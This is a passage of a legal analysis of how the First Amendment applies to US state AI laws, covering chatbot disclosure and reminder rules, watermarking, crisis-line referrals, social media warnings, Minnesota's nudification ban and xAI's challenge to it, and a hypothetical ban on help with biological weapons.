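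The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) apply to AI companions, which can sustain something like a relationship with a user. The Utah Legislature's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) covers mental health chatbots, and another Utah law, SB 226, covers other chatbots that deal with consumers. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, covers images, video and audio.

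| Law | Required notice | When | Penalty | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, all users | The chatbot is artificial and not human | When a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human | An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 243, users the operator knows are minors | The user is talking to AI and should take a break | Reminder at least every three hours | As above | 1 January 2026 |
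| New York | The user is "not communicating with a human" | At the start, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours | Up to $15,000 a day | 5 November 2025 |
| Utah, mental health chatbots | The chatbot is AI and not human | Before first use, after seven days away, and whenever the user asks | Up to $2,500 per violation | 7 May 2025 |
| Utah SB 226 | The user is dealing with AI | At the start of high-risk conversations, otherwise when the user asks | Up to $2,500 per violation | 7 May 2025 |
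| California SB 942 | A hidden mark, and the option of a visible label | In each generated image, video or audio clip | $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately | 2 August 2026 |

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's AI companion law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

### "This is an AI"

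A notice that a chatbot is software states an undisputed fact about the operator's own product, and a single line takes up almost none of the conversation. The harder question under Zauderer is whether the notice concerns commercial speech. A chatbot that discusses Plato is not selling anything at that moment, even if the user pays $20 a month for it. The state would answer that the notice describes the service rather than the conversation.

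That answer is only slightly weaker for a free service if the company shows advertisements or hopes to sell subscriptions later. California's training data law covers free systems too, and in xAI's case Judge Bernal treated the summaries the law requires as commercial speech. A hobbyist who lets strangers talk to a home-made character for free has a stronger objection. SB 243 seems to cover the hobbyist too, because it defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a Californian.

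If the notice is not commercial speech, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, even if it only states a fact. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. But the Court added in a footnote that a state could make fundraisers disclose that they were professionals. A notice that a chatbot is a program is similar, since both disclose what kind of speaker the listener is dealing with, without changing the rest of the conversation.

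It also matters when a law requires the notice. For adults, SB 243 requires it only where a reasonable person would otherwise be deceived, which is the problem *Zauderer* addressed. New York requires it in every case, even when an app's name already makes clear that it is an AI. That makes New York's law more vulnerable. The notice required of unlicensed clinics in *NIFLA* was also true, but it failed because California had no evidence that anyone was mistaken about the clinics.

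Utah has moved towards requiring AI disclosure in fewer situations. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored SB 226, thought in hindsight that the state's previous AI law was too broad, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Deepfakes, policing, mental health and more*. His bill kept the up-front notice for high-risk conversations, such as those where a chatbot gives medical, legal or financial advice. It also protects businesses whose AI identifies itself as AI at the start and throughout the conversation, as Alston & Bird explain. This protection gives businesses a reason to label more than the law requires.

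Disclosure laws in California and New York need not disrupt fictional characters, because they place the duty on the operator and do not require the character to make the announcement. An app can show a banner above the chat while a character, such as a pirate captain, stays in role. A law that made the character announce that it was a language model would interrupt the story with the state's words. SB 243 also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about subjects such as self-harm.

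Utah's duty to disclose AI use when asked could disrupt a detective story in which one character asks another whether she is an android. SB 226 mostly avoids this problem by requiring the request to be clear and unambiguous.

### Reminders every three hours

New York's reminder goes to people who have already seen the notice. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, defended the reminder in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, saying that people who know they are talking to AI still start to treat it as human, and that an interruption can stop them from becoming attached to it.

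The worry is plausible, but it changes the argument. Courts review required disclosures leniently because they inform customers, whereas Bores wants the reminder to affect how users feel about something they already know. An operator could compare it to the picture of a crying woman that the D.C. Circuit rejected for cigarette packs in 2012. The state could reply that people lose sight of facts over a long evening, and that a sentence every three hours intrudes very little.

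FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) objects that blanket notices cover many ordinary conversations where nobody needs a warning, such as four hours of Spanish practice with a companion chatbot. FIRE also argues that required labels make developers and users express views they may not hold. That objection applies much better to a warning about harm than to a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, because no operator believes its chatbot is human.

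FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* compares chatbot laws to social media laws that courts have blocked. Many of those laws required users to prove their age or get a parent's consent before using a site. A reminder doesn't stop anyone from using a chatbot, so the comparison is weaker for reminders than for the age checks that FIRE criticises in the same article.

California's legislators addressed some of these objections before SB 243 passed. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 243* describes an earlier version that required a notice at the start of every conversation and reminders for every user. That version also barred operators from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a rule that FIRE had criticized as vague. The final law dropped the rule on rewards and kept the three-hour reminder only for users the operator knows are minors. It requires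 the reminder "by default", which suggests that users may be able to switch it off. If a court applied a stricter test than Zauderer, New York would have to explain why it needed to interrupt adults when California did not.

Penalties can make even a short notice more burdensome, as they did for Florida's rule requiring platforms to explain each removal. If a faulty timer skipped one reminder for 10,000 children, SB 243 would expose the operator to at least $10 million in damages if each child could show that the missing reminder had injured them, though few probably could.

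### Whether labels change what people believe or do

Under the Central Hudson test, a state needs some evidence that its notice will help. Whether experiments on AI labels provide that evidence depends on what the state wants the label to achieve.

The strongest evidence for telling people that they are dealing with a machine comes from a sales experiment. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Chatbots that did not disclose that they were machines sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed this before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, and customers were curt with it.

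That result helps a state show that the disclosed fact matters to customers. A business could cite the same figure to argue that the burden is heavy, but a court is unlikely to sympathise with a seller that loses sales because its customers learned something true. But the calls took place years ago, and the effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before. It would probably be weaker still for a companion app, whose users chose to talk to a machine.

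A label does much less to stop AI from persuading people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far their views moved.

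This study would make it harder for a state to defend a label as protection against manipulation, though the state could cite the 95% figure if its only aim were to let people know who wrote a message.

Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, participants rated it as less accurate and were less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling the headline false. A visible label would thus cause a publisher who used AI to write an accurate headline to lose some credibility.

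None of these experiments tested a reminder on someone who had spent months talking to the same companion. Such a person might benefit from the interruption, ignore it, or find it painful. A trial that measured which of these happens would make New York's defence of its reminder much stronger.

### Marks on images, video and sound

The AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generative systems are open to Californians and have more than a million monthly users or visitors. It does not apply to text, so it does not cover chatbot conversations. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the Act's three main duties. The company must let users add a clear visible label to what they make. It must embed a hidden mark in every image, video or audio clip, giving the system's name and version, the date and a unique identifier. It must also offer a free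 tool that detects the mark. A company that learns a licensee has disabled the marks must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

The Act was due to start in January 2026, but the legislature postponed it to August and then amended it again through SB 1000, which became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, 2026). A March version of the bill removed both the visible label option and the million-user threshold (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1000 (Becker)*, 2026). The pending bill still contained those changes in August, when Morgan Lewis wrote about it. If the final text kept them, the Act now relies on hidden marks alone and applies to much smaller developers.

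The visible label raises few First Amendment problems, because users decide whether to add it. The hidden mark is compulsory, but it contains only undisputed facts about the developer's product and doesn't cover any of the picture.

A user who makes a protest poster could still object to the mark. The poster is not commercial speech, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, as in *X Corp.* The state would answer that the mark is the developer's statement about its tool and not part of the poster's message. That answer seems right as long as the mark identifies only the system.

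The argument would be less convincing if the mark identified the user. The Supreme Court protected anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and people who criticise the powerful often have good reasons to hide their names. The Act requires data about the system and limits what the detection tool may do with personal information. But in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, the Act's author promises tools that will show where content came from "and, in many cases, who created it". A unique identifier could also lead back to a user if the developer keeps records that link the two.

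Becker defends the Act mainly as a protection against fraud. Scammers clone the voices of people's relatives, and older adults are especially vulnerable. He says the goal is to help people decide whom to trust, not to tell them what to believe. A hidden mark does little for someone who answers a panicked phone call, since nobody checks a file's origin during a call. It may do more online, where from 1 January 2027 large platforms must detect the marks and show users what they contain. From 2028, makers of cameras and recorders must let users include similar information.

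### A label for political satire

California also tried to require visible labels on political parody, but lost in court. AB 2839, a 2024 law, let almost anyone who received a deceptive election deepfake sue over it. The law covered realistic fakes that were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and fakes likely to undermine confidence in an election. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label saying it had "been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody".

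Christopher Kohls, the parodist who later lost in Minnesota for lack of standing, sued on the day California's governor signed the law. Two weeks later, the judge suspended it in *Kohls v. Bonta* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). The state did not appeal, according to HLLI's web page *Kohls v. Bonta*, written by Kohls's lawyers. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also makes political humour, then joined the case.

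In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge John Mendez ruled for all three. He agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections, citing the fake Biden robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. But he found that the law favoured one viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and allowed fakes that helped. He also found that it covered far more than it needed to, since California could have limited it to lies about when and where to vote, or to falsehoods that actually intimidate or obstruct voters.

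California argued that the plaintiffs had nothing to fear, because obvious parody does not look authentic. But Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken some of the plaintiffs' videos for real, and California had said earlier in the case that a voter might have believed Kohls's video of Kamala Harris. Anyone making such a video would therefore feel compelled to add the label.

California wanted the court to treat the label like a campaign finance disclosure, which gets a milder test. Mendez instead applied strict scrutiny because the label would sit inside a creative work, and he wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The law's font rules would have made the label fill the whole screen in many videos, which he compared to San Francisco's oversized health warning.

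The state then suggested that the court delete the font rule and keep the label. Mendez refused because, with the rest of the law gone, the label requirement would have applied to jokes but not to fakes meant to deceive, and California could not explain why it had more interest in labelling the jokes.

A legislature could correct the size of a label and require it on every realistic fake, but it would have more trouble avoiding the effect on parody, which often depends on letting the audience work out what is going on. A small line of text at the end of a video spoils the joke much less than a banner over its first scene. A hidden mark does not spoil the joke at all, so SB 942 should be much safer than AB 2839 from a challenge over the next video Kohls makes with AI. Judge Mendez's order protects only the named plaintiffs and does not bind other judges.

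### Referral to a crisis line

California and New York both require AI companions to refer a user to help if the user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's rule, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires reasonable efforts to detect such thoughts and a notification that points the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line. California's SB 243 makes the referral part of a wider protocol for preventing content about self-harm.

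An operator required to refer users to a crisis line could object, as the licensed clinics did in *NIFLA*, that the notice is about a service it does not provide, even though the line's existence is a fact and few people object to suicide prevention. The state's best reply is that the Court did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, and that an emergency referral belongs in that category, unlike a notice about abortion.

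The referral would have a fair chance even under strict scrutiny. Preventing suicide is a compelling interest. The Court told California in *NIFLA* that it could advertise its own services instead, but an advertisement cannot reach someone at the moment she tells a chatbot that she wants to die. Neither law requires the operator to end the conversation. FIRE reports that a New York bill, S 5668, would have shut down certain companions for 24 hours after a user expressed possible thoughts of self-harm. A court would have much more reason to block that requirement, because it would take away the user's access to speech, possibly when she most wanted someone to talk to.

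The main drawback of these notices is false alarms. A novelist who writes a suicidal character with a chatbot's help may see the hotline number many times, and neither law has an express exception for fiction. But a court could decide that a user "expresses" suicidal thoughts only when the thoughts are the user's own. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many referrals they made. The totals will show how often the notices appear, but not how many people called the hotline.

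### Warnings that the product may harm

SB 243 also requires operators to tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". The warning is mild, and the law does not set its size or require operators to repeat it, but suitability for children is a matter of opinion. In *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006), the Seventh Circuit rejected an Illinois law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games needed it was subjective and controversial. California's notice makes no claim about any particular chatbot, which helps the state's case but also makes the notice less informative, since the same words would be true of most films.

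No AI law discussed here requires a stronger warning, but a California social media law does. *Assembly Bill No. 56* (2025), due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires platforms with addictive feeds to display a warning in the Surgeon General's name. The warning states that social media may benefit some young people but is associated with "significant mental health harms" and "has not been proven safe for ...".

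The warning must fill at least a quarter of the screen for ten seconds when a user first opens the platform each day, unless the user closes it. After three hours of use, and every hour after that, it must fill three quarters of the screen for thirty seconds, and the user cannot close it. Platforms may skip the warning for users whom they have reasonably determined to be over 17. An earlier draft made the later warnings last ninety seconds, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A teenager who spent five hours on a platform would see three of the long warnings, which would take up ninety seconds, or about half a percent of those five hours.

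NetChoice challenged AB 56, California's social media warning law, in October 2026 (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). It argues that the state may not force a service to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government (Law360, *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Calvert (2026), in *The Right Not to Speak*, agrees with NetChoice that the law is probably unconstitutional, because it makes platforms express the state's subjective opinion.

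NetChoice is also suing over similar laws in other states. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) against Minnesota says that people use these sites to read the news and watch religious services, and that the warning would appear every time they did. MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026) quotes an amended complaint that calls the mental health effects of social media a "highly controversial" topic. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November (Foster, *NetChoice Sues New York*, 2026). Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has already suspended a comparable law in Colorado.

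The states reply that these are ordinary product warnings. Eighteen attorneys general have asked the Tenth Circuit to uphold Colorado's law. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, describes the law as requiring "fact-based notices" about products that many users find addictive. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that co-sponsored AB 56 with California's attorney general, cites extensive research linking social media to mental health problems in young people. AB 56 mentions a study in which children who spent at least three hours a day on social media had double the risk of poor mental health.

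Like the softened glyphosate warning, California's warning is literally true, since the Surgeon General did issue it. The glyphosate warning still failed because of the danger it implied. Parents who read that a product "has not been proven safe" will probably conclude that it is dangerous. The phrase is also hard to disprove, because nobody can prove that a medium is safe for every child. California has more scientific support for this warning than it had for the glyphosate one, though a link between heavy use and poor mental health does not show which causes the other.

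The size of the later warnings may be an even bigger problem. California would have to explain to the Ninth Circuit why its warnings must fill three quarters of a screen when San Francisco could not justify filling a fifth of an advertisement. The state could point out that its warnings are brief, while a cigarette pack carries its warning permanently. AB 56 lets courts strike out one part and leave the rest in force, so a judge might suspend the hourly warnings and keep the daily one, which users can close at once.

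AB 56 probably does not cover a chatbot that has no feed, but the ruling will matter to any legislature that wants a harm warning on AI companions. A state that required every companion to open with the words "Not proven safe for teenagers" would probably have less evidence for its warning than California has, because companions are newer than social media and researchers have had less time to follow their users. The state would have a better chance in court if it required a narrower statement that the operator could check, such as whether anyone had tested the product on people under 18.

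## Laws that forbid particular outputs

If a legislature thinks labeling a dangerous answer is not enough, it can forbid AI systems to give that answer. A court first asks whether everything the ban covers belongs to an unprotected category, such as obscenity or fraud. If not, the state normally has to satisfy strict scrutiny, because the ban depends on what the answer says.

### Harmful speech that the Constitution protects

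Much harmful speech falls outside the categories that the First Amendment leaves unprotected. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the federal government defended a ban on selling videos of illegal animal cruelty by arguing that courts should weigh the value of a kind of speech against its harm to society. The Supreme Court called that idea "startling and dangerous" and struck down the ban, eight to one. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot's answers are speech, the First Amendment probably protects its essay denying the Holocaust and its tips for hiding an eating disorder from one's parents.

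Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes covers even those that are neither defamatory nor fraudulent. Christopher Kohls challenged the law, and the social media company X later did too. In MPR News' *Elon Musk's social media platform X sues Minnesota over political deepfake ban* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein said that a defamed candidate could sue and that the state could probably punish deepfakes used for fraud. But he said Minnesota had criminalized a whole category of content, which he thought generally goes far beyond what the First Amendment allows.

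The First Amendment protects even some sexual images that appear to show children. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of real children, largely because producing them involves abusing a child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children, because nobody had abused a child to make them. States can still ban such images if they are obscene. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects images made by altering innocent pictures of real children.

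The Eighth Circuit, which is now hearing xAI's appeal, considered an altered picture in *United States v. Anderson* (2014). A man had pasted his young half-sister's face onto a picture of adults having sex. The court did not treat the picture as automatically unprotected, because no child had taken part in the sex. It applied strict scrutiny and still upheld the ban as applied to him, because the picture harmed the girl it appeared to show. Minnesota could therefore win under strict scrutiny even if the court decides that the images its law covers are not automatically unprotected.

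### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* (HF 1606) prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other software from letting a user "nudify" an image with it, or nudifying one on a user's behalf. Nudifying an image means making it show an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the identifiable person. The law also bans advertising such a service. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, so it does not cover ordinary photo-editing software.

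The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times her actual damages and for punitive damages.

HF 1606 does not require the company to have known about the image or to have been careless. By contrast, Minnesota's election deepfake law applies only to someone who "knows or reasonably should know" that the item is a deepfake (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law*, 2026). Another Minnesota bill targeted users who intentionally nudify a picture when they know or have reason to know that its subject did not consent. Texas also allows suits against the owners of websites and apps, but according to Fortune (2026), they are liable only if they knew the person had not consented or if they failed to take the image down promptly after a complaint.

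Three women told Minnesota legislators that a man they knew and trusted had made sexual images of them and dozens of other women from ordinary photographs. One of the three said she missed two months of work and went into debt.

#### What xAI objects to

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in July 2026. The company accepts that the state may act against people who spread fake nudes of others without their consent. Its main complaint is overbreadth, meaning that the law forbids too much protected speech along with the unprotected kind. It gives several examples:

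- Pictures without nudity. The definition of an intimate part includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. xAI says this covers shirtless men and people in swimwear.
- Satire. xAI submitted an AI-made picture of two politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers.
- Pictures with medical, scientific, artistic or journalistic value, for which the law has no exception.
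- Pictures whose subject consented.

xAI also objects that the law punishes companies that prohibit nudification and enforce the prohibition.

#### What the state answers

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first responds that xAI has no speech at stake because it supplies a tool and its users make the pictures. The state adds that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it forbids them to make nudified images and has sued one of them for doing so. Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' rights in *Garcia*, but that company wanted its users to have the conversations at issue. Although xAI's interests conflict with those of a user who wants a fake nude of a colleague, they do not obviously conflict with those of a user who wants an image of a politician in swimming trunks.

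A court would probably call the law content based, because whether software breaks it depends entirely on what the software's pictures show. The state also argues that the law is content neutral because it regulates what a tool can do. The exemption for skilled work supports this argument, since the same picture is lawful if somebody makes it by hand. But the exemption also makes it harder to argue that the picture itself does the harm, because a convincing fake that took a colleague an evening to make harms the woman it shows as much as one that took ten seconds. The state's better reason for the exemption is scale, since few people have the skill to make such a picture and almost anyone can type a request.

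On satire, the state replies that the law covers only realistic images and that people do not take parody for fact. This argument helped the state against Kohls, whose labelled parodies fell outside the election law. It is weaker here because the test in HF 1606 is whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe the scene. Viewers of an image of two governors wrestling would know that the match never happened, but some might still believe that the stomachs and thighs were the governors' own.

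The state does not deny that the law covers some pictures without nudity. It argues that a swimmer who poses in a Speedo chose to be seen that way, but a clothed man whom software puts into one did not. The concern about dignity is reasonable, but a picture of a man in swimwear is not obscene, and by making this argument the state concedes that the law covers protected speech.

As for consent, the state says that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. But a photograph can't show a patient how her body might look after breast reconstruction. Under HF 1606, a person is identifiable if she can recognise herself, so an app that automatically produced such a preview might break the law.

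These examples may not defeat the whole law, because xAI has brought a facial challenge and must show that HF 1606's unconstitutional applications greatly outweigh its constitutional ones. The state cites an estimate that a new image tool on a social media site produced about 3 million sexualised images in its first eleven days, including 23,000 of children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office has identified the tool as Grok. xAI offered no comparable figures for lawful images.

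If the court applied strict scrutiny, the state would also have to show that a narrower law would not work as well. xAI points to laws that punish the people who make or spread the images, and to the federal Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove them. The state replies that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them, and that a removal law helps only after someone has found the image. These are good reasons to regulate the tool, but they do not explain why the law covers inner thighs or consenting adults. A version that left those out would protect victims nearly as well.

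The state has a stronger case for restricting fake nudes of adults who did not consent, though it overstates the precedent it cites. It relies on *State v. Casillas* (2020) to argue that "revenge porn" is unprotected, but in that case the Minnesota Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to the state's law on spreading private sexual images and upheld it. That law applied to people who spread such images intentionally and who knew, or should have known, that the subject did not consent, a requirement HF 1606 lacks.

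### Four orders and no ruling on the First Amendment

Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend HF 1606 in July and again in September, mainly because xAI had sued so late. Frank's *Order* (2026) of 31 July records that he asked the two sides to agree on a pause while he heard the case, but they could not. The state pointed out that the challengers of another Minnesota law taking effect the same day, a ban on prediction markets, had sued between 19 May and 3 June, early enough for a ruling in July.

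In September Frank also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", contrasting xAI's weak showing of harm with the undisputed harm from nudified images. The state had argued that xAI would lose only money and could switch the feature off. Grok had already changed in Minnesota before the ruling, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). xAI appealed and asked Frank to suspend the law during the appeal, but he refused that too, according to *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (Miller, 2026).

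On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit issued a one-sentence order granting xAI the relief Frank had refused. This was surprising, because earlier in 2026 the same court had reversed an injunction in a First Amendment case after the trial judge presumed irreparable harm. The appeals judges may have thought that xAI was likely to win on free speech, or only that three months was not too long to wait.

None of the four orders decided whether Grok's pictures are speech, whether xAI can assert its users' rights, which test applies, or whether a state can punish a company for an image it did not know about. Frank wrote that he would consider the constitutional issues soon, because the state's motion to dismiss puts them "front and center". There appears to have been no later ruling by early December 2026, so the law remains suspended.

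### What the company has to know

HF 1606's most serious weakness may be that it has no mental-state requirement. Courts usually require some proof of fault even when the speech is unprotected, because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will also avoid lawful speech. Kosseff (2026) expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable (*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*).

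The Supreme Court first explained this in *Smith v. California*, the case of the Los Angeles bookseller. In *Hamling v. United States* (1974), it added that the government must prove that a seller of obscene material knew its character and contents, but not that the seller knew it was legally obscene.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) applied similar reasoning to threats. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, some of which frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him because a reasonable person would have found the messages threatening, without proving what he understood. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment, seven to two. It held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence.

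In defamation cases, the fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a state can let private individuals prove less, but it cannot make a publisher or broadcaster liable without any fault. Both were civil suits, so Minnesota cannot defend HF 1606 simply by saying its penalties are civil.

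#### Applying these rules to a model

Courts developed these rules for people who write, sell or publish something. An image model has no mental state that the law recognises, and nobody at the company sees a picture before the user does. A court would have to decide whose knowledge counts and what they have to know.

If the state had to prove that an employee knew about the particular picture, a developer would rarely be liable until somebody complained. The Texas law works roughly this way. Such a law would not help victims who never learn that a picture exists.

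Minnesota would rather rely on xAI's general knowledge of illegal uses of Grok. It argues in its brief that xAI can evidently identify and count those uses, since it made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in 2026, and so cannot claim ignorance like the "proverbial ostrich". xAI could answer that those reports show it was enforcing its rules. In any case, the state is arguing recklessness, which HF 1606 doesn't require it to prove. A small company whose excellent filter failed once would face the same maximum penalty for that picture as a company that had never installed a filter.

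The reasoning in *Smith* needs some adjustment for AI. A bookseller cannot read his whole stock, but software can check every picture before it reaches the user, so strict liability would not necessarily limit the supply to what a person has time to inspect. But filters make mistakes. If users asked for a million forbidden pictures and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, the remaining thousand could cost the developer up to $500 million. A cautious developer would tighten the filter until it also rejected beach photographs and medical illustrations, or would stop letting users edit pictures of people.

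A law based on recklessness would reduce that pressure. The state would have to prove that the company knew its tool posed a substantial risk of producing such images and released it or kept it running without reasonable safeguards. The state could use test results, complaints and internal messages as evidence, and would not need to show that anyone had seen a particular picture. Negligence would be easier to prove, since the state could ask what a careful developer would have done, as Colorado's original AI act did with its duty of reasonable care. *Gertz* allows negligence for some defamation claims, but *Counterman* suggests it may not be enough when the state itself punishes speech.

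All of this assumes that the law regulates speech. If the Eighth Circuit accepts that HF 1606 regulates only a product's functions, Minnesota could impose liability without fault, as states already do for many defective products.

### A ban on help with biological weapons

Suppose Congress prohibited AI developers from letting their models provide instructions or troubleshooting that would materially help someone make or use a biological weapon. Models could still explain how diseases spread, discuss the history of biological weapons, or argue about whether governments should have them.

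#### Speech integral to crime

The government would first argue that such help is part of a crime and therefore unprotected, and it would be right about some conversations. A 1999 federal statute makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student plans to use it for one. A developer that deliberately sold such instruction to terrorists would have no First Amendment defence.

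Most cases would differ from *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which the publisher conceded, for that case, that it had intended murderers to use its manual. An AI developer does not want its model to help an attacker. Many of the people asking would be students, novelists or scientists working on vaccines, and answering them would not be part of any crime. A general ban would therefore cover some protected speech, and the government would have to justify it under strict scrutiny.

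#### What *Holder* adds

The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government could ban people from advising foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful ways to settle disputes. The plaintiffs wanted to advise the Kurdistan Workers' Party in Turkey and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Chief Justice John Roberts did not use the words "strict scrutiny", but the Court has since treated the case as an example of it.

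Roberts reasoned that even peaceful training could free a group's other resources for violence, make the group look more legitimate, and strain relations with allied governments. He gave weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive, and did not require hard proof that any particular lesson would lead to an attack. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no good evidence that teaching people to petition the United Nations would assist terrorism. He would have required the government to prove that the speakers knew or intended that their help would further the groups' terrorist acts.

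A ban on weapons help is in one respect easier to defend than the law in *Holder*, because the instructions are dangerous in themselves, while lessons in international law were not. The ban also does not restrict opinions, just as the law in *Holder* left people free to praise the groups.

The identity of the listener is a bigger problem for the government. The plaintiffs in *Holder* wanted to work directly with organisations they knew the United States had designated as terrorist. Roberts stressed that the law did not cover independent speech, and he did not suggest that a ban on such speech would be constitutional, even if the speech benefited terrorists. A chatbot, by contrast, usually answers a stranger. The government could reply that developers choose to answer strangers, in private and in any number, but it could not assume that *Holder* settles the question.

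A state would also find the same ban harder to defend. The Court deferred to the federal government in *Holder* partly because the case concerned national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature has no comparable claim to expertise in either.

#### Whether the ban is narrow enough

Preventing an attack that could kill thousands of people is a compelling interest, but the government would still need to show a link between chatbot answers and such attacks. In *Brown*, the video game case, California lost partly because its studies did not show that violent games caused children to act aggressively. *Holder* suggests that courts would accept an informed prediction about weapons, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack. Tests showing that a model helped people complete difficult steps would make the prediction much more convincing.

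A challenger would point out that federal law already punishes people who develop biological weapons, and would propose less restrictive measures, such as tighter controls on the sale of dangerous materials. Punishment does little good after a mass killing, and sellers may miss a suspicious order, so the government could argue that it needs several safeguards at once. Minnesota's argument for stopping harm at the source is also stronger here, because an epidemic can't be taken down like online content.

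The wording of such a law would matter a great deal. A law against "dangerous information about pathogens" would cover answers to a nursing student's questions about infection. A narrower law would cover only answers that give material help with a weapon, and would let developers serve vetted researchers. It could also hold developers liable only if they recklessly failed to test or protect their models, and not for every answer that a determined user extracted.

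#### When the information is already public

A developer might object that much of the information is already in scientific journals, so restricting its model's output would protect nobody. The Supreme Court has accepted similar arguments. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), it overturned a damages award against a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name, partly because the police had already released it.

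In 1979, the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer objected that he had worked it out from public sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. The order was also a prior restraint rather than a penalty after publication.

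The government has a good reply in *Holder* to the objection that the information is already public. The Court let Congress forbid people to teach international law to foreign terrorist groups, even though any library has books on it, because personal instruction gives a group more than a book does. A model can likewise select the relevant facts, correct a user's mistakes and explain why an attempt failed. This help resembles an adviser personally handling a client's affairs, which Justice White, in *Lowe*, distinguished from publishing.

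The reply is weaker when the model only repeats a passage from a published textbook. If the publisher may keep selling the book, the government would struggle to explain why a chatbot may not quote it. Congress could avoid that problem by exempting material already available in substantially the same form, though a user could then try to piece together a method from exempt passages.

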